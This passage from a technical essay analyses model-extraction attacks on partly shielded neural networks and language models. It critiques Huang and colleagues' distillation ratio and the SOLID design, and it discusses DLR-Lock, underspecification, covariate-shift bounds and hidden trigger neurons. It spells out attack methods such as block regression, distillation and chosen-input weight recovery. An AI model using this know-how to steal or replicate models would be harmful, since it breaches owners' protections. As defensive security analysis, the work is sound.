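Block error is a natural score for SEM. It matters less for FT-closed, since distillation only optimizes for the right final output. It means very little for FT-all, because the exposed layers may have changed to suit the substitute, and the substitute might not work at all in the original network.

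Huang and colleagues judge all three by the *distillation ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\text{copy's average score on the task}}{\text{victim's average score on the task}}$$

Both scores compare a model's answers with the correct ones on sixteen standard benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability. Huang and colleagues also measured a *black-box baseline*, which is what an attacker achieves when the whole model is hidden and only its final answers are visible.

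One tested design follows DarkneTZ and hides only the last layer. The original DarkneTZ returns only the final result, so this version exposes more. It protected the models poorly. Under FT-all, the four models in the main comparison had average ratios across the benchmarks of between 73.7% and 88.9%.

A substitute trained only on the hidden layer's own output did about as well, judged by the whole model's answers, as one trained on those answers. For Llama2-70B, the largest model, the average was 77.9% under FT-all, 78.1% under FT-closed and 77.4% under SEM. Only one layer was hidden, and it was next to the output, so an error had little of the network left in which to grow.

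### Why the ratio measures accuracy

The evidence doesn't support the abstract's claim that these attacks can produce "a functionally equivalent replica of the victim model". Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's success in terms of both accuracy and fidelity, but the distillation ratio doesn't compare the copy's answers with the victim's. The ratio depends on the victim only through its average score, so a copy could reach 100% by getting as many questions right as the victim, even if they were different questions.

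The results for Llama2-70B also vary widely between tests. The table gives the ratio for the design that hides only the last layer and for the black-box baseline, both under FT-all. PIQA has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, and MMLU has four-option exam questions. BBH has hard reasoning tasks, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and NaturalQuestions has factual questions that need an exact written answer.

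| Test | Victim's score | Ratio, last layer hidden | Ratio, everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.69 | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| MMLU | 63.09 | 96.7% | 36.5% |
| BBH | 61.40 | 93.3% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 53.15 | 79.6% | 0.06% |
| NaturalQuestions | 32.38 | 40.1% | 0% |

The NaturalQuestions result alone rules out functional equivalence. The copy scored about 13% and the victim 32.38%, so they must have answered at least 19% of the questions differently. The PIQA result is compatible with near-perfect agreement but does not show it. By the bounds in the previous section, two models with accuracies of 80.7% and 80.1% may agree on anywhere from 61% to 99% of the questions.

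The baseline column shows how much of a ratio can come from guessing. When everything is hidden, the attacker's copy gets 50.82% on PIQA, about what random guessing would give, but this is still a ratio of 63%. Guessing gives a higher ratio when the victim is weaker. On a four-option test where the victim scores 30%, a copy that picks at random gets a ratio of 83%.

A simple correction is to subtract the guessing score from both:

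$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{copy's score} - \text{guessing score}}{\text{victim's score} - \text{guessing score}}$$

For PIQA, this lowers the baseline from 63% to under 3%, and the copy with one hidden layer from 99.3% to about 98%. So the high ratio for the last-layer design is real, but the 63% is almost entirely an artefact. The 22.8% average that the paper gives for a fully hidden Llama2-70B is too, since it comes from multiple-choice and yes/no tests, while the scores on open-ended tests are practically zero.

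Some ratios exceed 100%, which means the copy was more accurate than the victim. Llama2-7B's copy reached about 110% on MMLU when only the last layer was hidden. Half of the attackers' 51,000 training examples came from a set of practice questions for MMLU, which probably helped.

The scoring rule also matters. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues hid the last two layers of Llama2-70B. On SQuADv2, a reading test, the copy kept 53% of the victim's score when the scoring gave credit for partial overlap with the correct answer, but only 3% when it required a word-for-word match. The copy seems to have found roughly the right part of the passage but almost never the exact answer.

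### Early layers and the theorem behind them

The proposed design, SOLID, instead hides the first layer or the first two. In Llama2-70B, it hides 2.5% of the parameters according to the paper's table (the text gives 1.25%, but two layers out of 80 make 2.5%), and the average ratio falls to 21.9%, compared with 22.4% under SEM and 22.8% for a fully hidden model. Increasing the attackers' data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised SOLID's average on Llama2-7B only from 25.3% to 25.8%, while the average for the last-layer design rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. After adaptation, models with hidden early layers scored close to fully open ones on most tasks.

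Position seems to matter gradually. When Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, the ratio was 37% with layer 16 hidden, 63% with layer 22 and 86% with layer 30, against 31% for a fully hidden model. (These figures divide average scores instead of averaging the ratios, which raises the baseline a little.)

They explain the pattern with a theorem about an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The input is a table $X$ with one row per token (a word or part of a word), and layer $i$ computes

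$$X + A_i X$$

where $A_i$ is a table of attention weights whose rows each sum to 1. There are no feed-forward blocks, which real transformers have between their attention steps. The theorem also assumes that:

- the network is infinitely deep, and the output is rescaled to a fixed length;
- one layer is hidden, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way through, and all the others are exact copies of the victim's;
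- the weights that determine attention stay below a fixed bound $D$ in every layer;
- the substitute's weights come from a continuous probability distribution, so no exact value has a positive probability;
- the set of possible inputs is countable and does not include the all-zero table.

Under these assumptions there is a critical depth $\alpha^*$ between 0 and 1. If the hidden layer comes before $\alpha^*$, the copy's output almost surely has rank one, and every token has the same vector. This output is useless because the model can no longer tell the words of a sentence apart. If the hidden layer comes after $\alpha^*$, there is some victim for which this collapse does not occur on every input, whatever weights the substitute has.

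The proof is a race between two growth rates. If all tokens share the same value in a column of $X$, each layer doubles it, because the attention rows sum to 1 and the residual connection adds the original. Differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most $1 + \beta$ per layer, where $\beta$ is below 1 and depends on $D$. After a hidden layer at depth $\alpha$, a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the network remains in which the shared part can double. It wins the race if $2^{1-\alpha} > 1 + \beta$, which gives

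$$\alpha^* = \log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the critical depth is about 0.415, so the guarantee covers hidden layers in the first 41% of the network. An error made early can grow through more layers, as in the bound above for later layers.

The theorem has two weaknesses as an explanation of the experiments. First, one step of the proof assumes that the eigenvectors of an attention table are always at right angles, which is true of symmetric tables but not of attention in general. Under that assumption, every layer would exactly double the sum of each column. But with two tokens and attention rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the column (1, 0) becomes (1.9, 0.5), so its sum goes from 1 to 2.4 instead of 2. The proof may be repairable, because values that all tokens share do double.

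The more serious problem is that the argument applies to the victim too. Huang and colleagues reason that a substitute's output must collapse because randomised training gives it weights from a continuous distribution. The victim's weights also came from randomised training, so if the theorem described real transformers, the victim would have collapsed too, yet it works. The part about late layers is also weaker than it may sound, since it shows only that some victim escapes the collapse, not that late layers are easy to copy.

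The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, though their results vary by model. The ratio began to rise around layer 14 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 24 of 32 in Mistral-7B, but within the first two layers of the small models Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. In OPT-350M, hiding the middle layers worked best.

SOLID chooses how many layers to hide by giving the hidden layers random weights and measuring the model's loss without training. This "distillation difficulty" predicted the ratio well in four of the models, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.98, but poorly in OPT-350M, at about −0.33.

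In the SEM result, the attacker has both the input and the output of the hidden layers, yet regression onto them still gives a copy that does no better than guessing. Either the substitute had a large block error, or it had a small one that the later layers amplified. The difference matters for judging how safe the design is, because a poor fit might improve with better training. The published tables report task scores but not block errors, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

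### A developer who replaces its own blocks

Sakamoto and colleagues show that errors in early blocks don't necessarily ruin a network's answers. They replaced the feed-forward block in every layer of Qwen3, a family of openly published language models, and still got working models. Their method, DLR-Lock, is meant to deter people from retraining a published model for harmful uses. It swaps each feed-forward block for a long chain of thin layers with about the same number of parameters. Running the chain takes little extra memory because each intermediate result can be discarded, but training has to keep them all, so adapting the model takes much more memory.

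Unlike a thief, the developer has the original weights, can run any input through any block, and can do a large amount of training once. But the procedure resembles the attacks. In the first phase, which corresponds to SEM, the developer trains each new block separately to reproduce its original's output, minimising relative squared error. In the second phase, which corresponds to FT-closed, all the new blocks are in place, and the developer freezes the rest of the network and trains them together so that the model's next-token probabilities match the original's over the 1,000 tokens the original ranks as most likely.

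The second phase is necessary because small errors in the individual blocks compound as the activations pass through the network. Some block errors are available for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After a training run a tenth of the usual length, the relative squared error was about 0.0005 for the blocks in layers 2 and 14 and 0.0059 for the block in layer 27. Those errors are roughly 2% and 8% of the length of the blocks' outputs.

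The table shows the whole model's results after full-length training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. BoolQ is a yes/no reading test.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | After regression | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, web text used for fitting | 14.9 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
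| Perplexity, WikiText | 21.5 | 182 | 23.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 40.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | 33.7 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| PIQA (%) | 67.3 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| BoolQ (%) | 63.8 | 62.6 | 63.8 |

After regression alone, the model's perplexity on WikiText was more than eight times the original's, but its accuracy on BoolQ fell by only 1.2 points, which would give it a distillation ratio of 98% on that task. The table also shows that block error is a limited measure of success, since blocks that were each only a few per cent off together made the model barely usable on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

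Block error is still a good training target. Sakamoto and colleagues tried many ways of splitting the computing budget between the two phases, and skipping regression gave a worse model at every budget. Training on the final answers works much better when the blocks are already close to the originals.

The remaining gap is larger in bigger models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the locked model matched the original's perplexity on the fitting text almost exactly (11.94 against 11.95), but its MMLU score fell from 55.4% to 48.5%. At 8 billion parameters, MMLU fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, PIQA fell by about two points, and WikiText perplexity rose from 9.83 to 12.13. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the 8-billion-parameter model kept about 69% of its MMLU performance and 92% of its PIQA performance.

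Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. All three models got the same amount of distillation, so the larger ones got less relative to their size. The web text used for fitting also differed from Qwen3's training data, which is not public. Tripling the distillation steps for the smallest model brought its WikiText perplexity back to 21.5, the same as the original's, but took about twice the total computation. They conclude that the gap comes from too little distillation. That may be right, but they report only perplexity for the longer runs, and perplexity was already a poor guide to MMLU in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

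To test the explanation about data, they trained three models and fitted the new blocks on the same text. Accuracy changed by at most 2.9 points on any benchmark. But the models were too weak to test the loss of knowledge, because they scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, no better than guessing. On the three benchmarks where the models were clearly better than chance, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points after locking.

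Sakamoto and colleagues also call their new blocks "functionally equivalent" to the old ones, and their definition of a successful lock requires the model to stay almost as good on every later task. The MMLU result for the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't fit either description. A drop from 73.0% to 58.1% means the locked model and the original gave different answers to at least 14.9% of the questions, and possibly as many as 68.9%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

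## What activations from ordinary use leave undetermined

The replacement blocks in the locked Qwen3 models had small errors even on text similar to the text used to fit them. A replacement that matched every recorded output exactly could still differ from the shielded block on inputs that the recordings don't cover.

### Weights that fit every recording

A block might receive two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and compute $y = 2a + b$. If the two numbers are always equal in ordinary use, the recordings contain only cases like (1, 1) → 3 and (2, 2) → 6. A replacement with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ returns $(w_1 + w_2)a$ on these inputs, so it fits the recordings perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 3$. The true weights (2, 1) fit, but so do (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (10, −7). More recordings of this kind would not help, because each one gives the same equation.

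The candidates give different outputs whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. At (1, 0), the true block returns 2, and the other three return 1.5, 0 and 10.

The starting weights determine which of them training produces. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since $a = b$ in every recording, each nudge changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), the fit with the lowest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Training from (1, 0) happens to end at the true weights, and training from (0, 1) ends at (1, 2). Neural networks usually start from random weights.

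In a real layer, the same thing happens in many directions. If the recorded vectors have 1,000 entries but span only 900 dimensions, each row of weights can change in 100 independent directions without affecting any recorded output.

Two entries are rarely exactly equal, but they are more often nearly equal. If $a$ and $b$ typically differ by 0.01, the replacement with weights (1.5, 1.5) is off by only 0.005 in ordinary use, but by 0.5 at (1, 0). Perfectly precise recordings would be enough to determine the true weights, but a training run that stops when the average error is small will probably not find them.

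D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this problem in genetics, where many of the variants used for prediction are near-copies of one another. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different representative from every cluster of near-copies. The predictors performed about equally well on British people, the group used for training. Their performance varied much more on people outside that group, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

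Recordings from ordinary use sometimes determine the shielded block completely. In the four-layer example, each row of the shielded layer has three weights and a bias, and each recording in which the row's output is positive gives one linear equation in those four unknowns. Four independent equations determine the row, and so its output on every input, provided the owner knows that the block is a single ReLU layer. A single shielded layer with varied inputs is therefore much easier to recover than the $a = b$ example suggests.

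### A neuron that never fires

A positive output from a ReLU neuron gives an equation in its weights and bias, but a zero output gives only an inequality. Suppose one neuron in the block computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 5)$ and the recorded values of $a$ run from 0 to 4, so its recorded output is always zero. A replacement neuron $\text{ReLU}(wa + c)$ fits these recordings if $c \le 0$ and $4w + c \le 0$. The true values $(w, c) = (1, -5)$ satisfy both conditions, but so do $(100, -400)$ and $(0, 0)$. At $a = 7$ these three neurons return 2, 300 and 0.

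If a replacement neuron is silent on all the recordings, small changes to its weights don't change the error, so gradient descent doesn't update them. Removing the neuron would fit the recordings just as well.

D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, and the $a = b$ example is such a system. The shielded block is one of the functions that fit the recordings, but the recordings alone don't determine which one. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because $a = b$ in those too.

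One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day and an infectious period of 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as do a rate of 0.7 and a period of 2 days. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second.

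"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from misleading training data. Misleading data should make identically trained models go wrong in the same way, whereas underspecified models go wrong in different ways. The paper reports results for 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

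### When the mix of inputs changes

The recordings give some protection if the new inputs are of the same kinds as the old ones and only their frequencies change, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a learner has labelled samples from a source distribution and unlabelled ones from a target distribution. The classical version assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both. That assumption is often doubtful in medicine or economics, but it holds exactly for a shielded block, apart from rounding, because the same input vector always gives the same output vector.

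Let $p_{\text{old}}(z)$ be the frequency of input $z$ in the use that the owner recorded, $p_{\text{new}}(z)$ its frequency later, and $L(z)$ the replacement's error on it. The *density ratio* is $r(z) = p_{\text{new}}(z)/p_{\text{old}}(z)$. Then

$$E_{\text{new}} = \sum_z p_{\text{new}}(z)L(z) = \sum_z p_{\text{old}}(z)\,r(z)L(z) \le r_{\max}\,E_{\text{old}}$$

The middle step rewrites the new frequency as the old frequency times the density ratio $r(z)$. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this identity for general distributions. Replacing every $r(z)$ with the largest ratio shows that the new average error is at most that ratio times the old average error.

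Suppose 1% of the plant app's photographs are taken at night, and the copy disagrees with the victim on 0.1% of all photographs. The app then becomes popular with moth watchers, and half of its photographs are now night shots. The share of night shots has grown 50-fold and the share of other photographs has roughly halved, so disagreement can rise to at most 5%. It reaches 5% if all the old disagreements were on night shots, in which case the copy already disagreed with the victim on a tenth of them.

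The bound weakens quickly when an input has many entries. If an input has 100 independent entries and no value of any entry becomes more than 1.2 times as common, the density ratio for the whole vector can still reach $1.2^{100}$, about 83 million. For many pairs of distributions, the ratio has no maximum. A common remedy is to weight each recording by its density ratio during training, but *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites earlier work in which this correction was fragile even under seemingly minor shifts.

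For a chest X-ray, $p_{\text{old}}$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. X-rays don't contribute to the old average error, so $E_{\text{old}}$ can be zero however large the error on X-rays is. Disagreement still has a weaker bound because it can't exceed 100% on any input. If a share $u$ of the new inputs is of kinds that never occurred before, the new disagreement is at most $u + r_{\max}E_{\text{old}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest ratio among the other inputs. Block error has no upper limit, so even a few X-rays could make the average squared error arbitrarily large.

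### Three sets of vectors

Whether a mismatch matters depends on whether the block will ever receive the vector in question. There are three sets to consider, each containing the one before it:

- the *deployment set*, the activations that ordinary inputs produce;
- the *reachable set*, the activations that some possible input would produce;
- the *full space*, all vectors of the right length.

In the four-layer example, the deployment set contains the activations that plant photographs produce at the input to layer 3. The reachable set also contains the activations produced by X-rays and random noise images. The vector (−1, 0, 0) is only in the full space, because layer 2 ends with ReLU and never outputs a negative number.

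If the other layers stay as they are, a replacement that matches the shielded block on the reachable set makes the whole copy functionally equivalent to the victim. The victim computes $h(f(P(x)))$, where $P$ is layers 1 and 2 together, $f$ is the shielded layer and $h$ is layer 4. The copy computes $h(g(P(x)))$, where $g$ is the replacement. If $g$ equals $f$ on every vector that $P$ can return, the two outputs are the same for every $x$, and what $g$ does with (−1, 0, 0) doesn't matter. Matching on the whole reachable set may be more than is necessary, because some differences between $f$ and $g$ may not affect layer 4's output, as with the second entry in the previous section's example.

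In the $a = b$ example, if layer 2 contains two identical neurons, $a$ equals $b$ for every image, no image produces (1, 0), and all the fits are equally good. If the two neurons are different but happen to agree on plants, an X-ray may separate them, and then only the true weights give equivalence. The recordings are the same in both cases, but the owner can tell which case holds by reading the weights of layer 2, which is unshielded.

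For language models, the size of the reachable set depends on what counts as an input. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, consider text prompts. One could list all possible prompts, so the activations they produce form a countable set, which has no volume in the full space. Every other vector is a "hole" that no prompt produces. Their main theorem is that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, produces a hole with probability 1. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth non-linear functions, which excludes ReLU, and leaves open how near a hole may be to an activation that some prompt produces. If the original and replacement blocks are continuous and match at a point, they can't differ much at a hole very close to it.

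Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach an apparently opposite result, because they let the input be any list of vectors instead of words. In many modern language models each step has the form $g(x) = f(\text{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN is a layer normalisation, which rescales its input to a standard length. They prove that if $f$ is continuous, such a step can output every vector. The argument is short:

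1. The normalised input is bounded, so $f(\text{LN}(x))$ never has a length above some number $M$.
2. Producing a target $y$ means finding an $x$ with $x = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$.
3. The right-hand side is always within $M$ of $y$, so it sends a large enough ball around the origin into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous function that sends a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required $x$.

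A chain of such steps can also produce any output. Plain ReLU layers and standard attention without this wrapping don't have the property in general. Jiang and Haghtalab say the result doesn't carry over directly to attacks by prompt, which is consistent with the finding of Mishra and colleagues that prompts reach only a countable set of activations. A customer who only types is limited to that set, while someone who can write numbers into the first layer of an unshielded model may be able to reach the full space.

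### Retrained layers and chosen inputs

A thief who wants to adapt the copy to a new task will often retrain the exposed layers. Retraining changes $P$, which may then return vectors that the original $P$ never could. A replacement that made the copy equivalent before retraining may behave differently from the shielded block on those vectors.

In the $a = b$ example, the same retraining can make two models differ from the first step, even though they gave the same answer to every possible image beforehand. Suppose layer 2 contains two identical neurons, so that the replacement with weights (1.5, 1.5) is perfect. Gradient descent changes each neuron in layer 2 in proportion to the weight that the next block gives it. With the true block, the two neurons change in the ratio 2 to 1 and stop being identical at the first step, whereas with the replacement they change equally and stay identical.

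Choosing the inputs, by contrast, adds the missing information. In the linear example, one query at (1, 0) returns 2, which together with any recording gives both weights. An owner who can only submit images is limited to the reachable set, which is enough for equivalence while the other layers stay fixed. Writing arbitrary vectors into the memory shared with the TEE lets the owner query the full space, unless the TEE checks what it receives.

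Chosen inputs also help with the neuron that fires only above 5. The weight-recovery method of Jagielski and colleagues searches for the inputs at which a hidden neuron switches on or off, because the change in the network's slope there reveals that neuron's weights up to sign. For a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden neurons, the number of queries grows roughly as $h\log h + dh$. Recordings of ordinary use may not come near those switching points, however many recordings are collected.

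### Rare triggers

So far the gaps in the recordings have been permanent. Some behaviour does occur in ordinary use, but so seldom that a recording is likely to miss it. Suppose the plant app shows a special warning for one deadly fungus, and a photograph of it turns up once in a million. The chance that at least one is among 50,000 recorded photographs is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{50{,}000} \approx 4.9\%$$

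The owner would need about three million recordings for a 95% chance. Collecting even 50,000 on one phone would take nearly seven years at 20 photographs a day.

Even one photograph of the fungus in the training set may not be enough. It has a weight of only 1/50,000 in the average training error, and if a separate neuron produces the warning, it provides only one equation for determining all of that neuron's weights. Testing is unlikely to reveal the gap either, because a test set of 10,000 ordinary photographs has about a 1% chance of including the fungus.

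Fidelity drops by at most one photograph in a million, but the density-ratio bound guarantees nothing about photographs of the fungus. If the new inputs are all photographs of it, the density ratio is a million, so the bound on the disagreement rate is a million times one in a million, which allows disagreement on every input.

The theorem of Jagielski and colleagues on networks that return zero almost everywhere shows that a very small block can hide such a trigger, even from someone who chooses every input. The construction starts from the same kind of three-neuron bump as their subset-sum proof:

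$$T(x) = \frac{2}{b-a}\left[\text{ReLU}(x-a) + \text{ReLU}(x-b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)\right]$$

It is zero outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ and rises to 1 in the middle. (The formula in the paper's appendix lacks the factor of 2. Without it the bumps only reach ½, and with two or more of them the finished network would be zero everywhere.)

The network can compute a separate bump for each of $k$ input entries. Another neuron adds the bumps, subtracts $k - 1$ and applies ReLU, so its output is positive only if all $k$ entries are close to the middle of their intervals. If each entry has $p$ possible values and each interval contains only one of them, the output is positive for one of the $p^k$ combinations.

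With $k = 2$ and $p = 4$ there are 16 combinations. A result of zero rules out only the combination the owner submitted, so finding the right one can take 15 or 16 attempts. In general, the number of queries grows as $p^k$. With three entries of an 8-bit image, nine neurons and one more to combine them hide a response to one of about 16.8 million combinations. If the entries were uniformly random, 50,000 recordings would have about a 0.3% chance of including that combination.

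The theorem assumes that the owner sees only the network's input and final output. If the TEE held only the bump layer and returned its activations, the owner could see each neuron separately. With 8-bit entries, a neuron such as $\text{ReLU}(x - a)$ either never fires or fires with probability at least 1/256 on a uniformly random input, so ordinary recordings would soon reveal it. The exponential difficulty arises only when the shielded block contains both layers. The theorem also concerns a worst case and does not establish how often training produces such networks by accident.

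Even when the recordings determine the function, a learner may be unable to find it. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result by Das and colleagues on learning deep networks with random weights. Learners that use the data only through noisy averages, a class that includes gradient descent, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. It is unclear how far this applies to trained networks, whose weights are not random, and growth with depth matters less for a block of only one or two layers.

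### Does training favour the right function anyway?

These examples show that wrong functions can fit the recordings, but not that training will produce one. Networks have many more weights than training examples, so wrong functions that fit the training data nearly always exist, yet trained networks still do well on new data.

One explanation is that training favours simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the evidence. Many settings of a network's weights give the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability under random weights falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Teney and colleagues found a similar preference in untrained networks. If the victim's designers and the copy's maker both use gradient descent on similar architectures, the same preference shapes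 both blocks, and they might agree well beyond the recordings. This objection is serious and probably right in many cases.

But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that this explanation relies on simplicity more than anyone has justified. Classical learning theory has a theorem about the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class is limited enough in the patterns it can fit, a model's error on its training data is a good guide to its error on new data from the same distribution. Large networks don't meet that condition, as they can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this to good predictions.

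They also point out that the simplicity of a single model depends on how one describes it. In the linear example, the smallest-weight fit was (1.5, 1.5), which returned 1.5 at (1, 0), where the true answer is 2. Rescaling the second neuron of layer 2 to output $10b$ instead of $b$, and dividing the matching weight in the shielded block by 10, leaves the victim's function unchanged. But the smallest-weight fit to the new recordings has weights of about 0.03 and 0.30, and it returns 0.03 for the input that used to produce (1, 0). If the neuron outputs $b/10$ instead, the fit returns 2.97, though the true answer is still 2.

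A preference for simplicity is unhelpful when a neuron fires only on a rare trigger. If the neuron never fires in the recorded activations, the simplest explanation of those activations leaves it out.

The preference may also be too weak to pick out a single function. If it did pick one out, changing the random seed would make no difference, but the seed considerably changed the image classifiers' accuracy on pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple case, where the true function is linear. The learner is a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer, fitted with the smallest possible weights. In the limit of very large networks, two such learners with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen against one of them, roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other.

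## Measured agreement away from the training inputs

The analysis of very large networks at the end of the previous section predicts that two copies can look identical on ordinary data but produce different outputs after a small shift of the inputs. Several experiments on trained networks have tested for this effect. Most copy a whole network, and only a few replace single blocks.

### One clothing classifier, retrained ten times

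Jagielski and colleagues tested copying under conditions that gave the copier nearly every advantage. They trained a victim model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, had it label the training images, and trained copies on those labels. The victim was about 90% accurate on test images.

Such a training run depends on two random choices, the starting weights and the order of the images. Jagielski and colleagues controlled each separately, so a copy could share both, one or neither with the victim. They could not control the order in which the GPU adds up long lists of numbers, which may change from run to run. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

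They repeated each run ten times and measured agreement on ordinary test images, images of uniformly random noise, and adversarial examples. They made the adversarial examples by shifting every pixel of a test image about a tenth of the brightness range in the direction that increases the victim's error.

| Inputs | Nothing shared | Same starting weights | Same image order | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
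| Test images | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Uniform noise | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

When the models shared neither random choice, they disagreed on 6.6% of test images, 32.9% of adversarial examples and 39.8% of noise images. Sharing both choices reduced disagreement a little on the adversarial and noise images and hardly at all on the test images. Sharing only one didn't reduce it on any of the three.

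Even with both shared, the models gave different answers to about one test image in 16 and one adversarial example in four. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the GPU's rounding alone. That is right if the figures measure agreement among the ten copies, as described in the paper's text. If they measure fidelity to the victim, as described in the caption, the training labels also differ, because the victim presumably learned from the true ones.

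The 60% agreement on noise is hard to interpret, even with ten classes. A noise image has no correct answer that both models could find independently, but they can still agree by chance because classifiers often put most noise images into one or two classes. If two unrelated models each put three-quarters of the images into the same class, they would agree on at least 56% of them.

These results are for whole networks, where training has to find every layer from the final answers. The owner of a partly shielded network has to find only one block. If that block is a single ReLU layer with varied inputs, the recordings determine it and the random choices don't affect the result. The disagreement rates in the table are therefore probably too high for a one-layer block. In a block of several layers, nobody outside the TEE sees the outputs of some neurons, so the random choices matter again, but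 the table doesn't show how much.

### Students that do well and still disagree

Developers often use distillation for an innocent purpose, training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" so that the product runs more cheaply. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, checked how well the students match. They measured agreement on the top answer and also the KL divergence, which compares the full lists of probabilities:

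$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j(\log p_j - \log q_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the teacher's probability for answer $j$ and $q_j$ is the student's. The two measures can rank students in opposite orders. If the teacher gives "mint" 51% and "nettle" 49%, a student that gives them 99% and 1% has the same top answer as the teacher but a divergence of about 1.57, while a student that gives them 49% and 51% has a different top answer but a divergence of 0.0008.

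Stanton and colleagues also added a control that many extraction papers lack. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the control is a second student, trained by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. If it agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, distillation has transferred nothing specific to the original teacher.

On handwritten digits, distillation produced a student that agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 images, with an accuracy of 84% to 86%. The student had the same architecture and was trained on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With a larger network, ResNet-56, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement was far below 99%, even when the training set included artificially generated images.

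The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have matched it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues considered two other explanations for the mismatch. A faithful student and an unfaithful one might behave the same on the training images, which is the problem of undetermined functions from the previous section. Or training might fail to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. They conclude that this second problem is a key reason. A replacement block could have the same problem, and more recordings would not fix it.

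In one experiment, they split the training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or on both. Students distilled on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but agreed with the teacher less than students distilled on the other half. A plausible reason is that a teacher makes few mistakes on images it was trained on, so its outputs for them add little information beyond the correct labels. Recordings from a product in use would mostly contain inputs the victim wasn't trained on, which on this evidence is an advantage for someone who wants fidelity.

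Higher agreement with the teacher did not always make the student more accurate. When ResNet-56 was both teacher and student, enlarging the training set raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so clearly more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

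Later work disputes how general this conflict is. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the accuracy gained from distillation, even when teacher and student have the same architecture. The two results may be compatible, because the 2025 paper concerns training sets smaller than the full one, where a student has a lot to learn from its teacher, while Stanton and colleagues enlarged theirs. Agreement never reached 100% in the newer experiments either.

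The connection looks weaker in language models, where *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only weak correlations between a student's performance and its fidelity to the teacher. But it measures fidelity by how similar the two models' written answers are, and two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may have little wording in common, so the result is weaker evidence about agreement on final answers.

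The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded. The distillation ratio of Huang and colleagues is this kind of evidence, because it divides the copy's score by the victim's.

### Learning the task or learning the model

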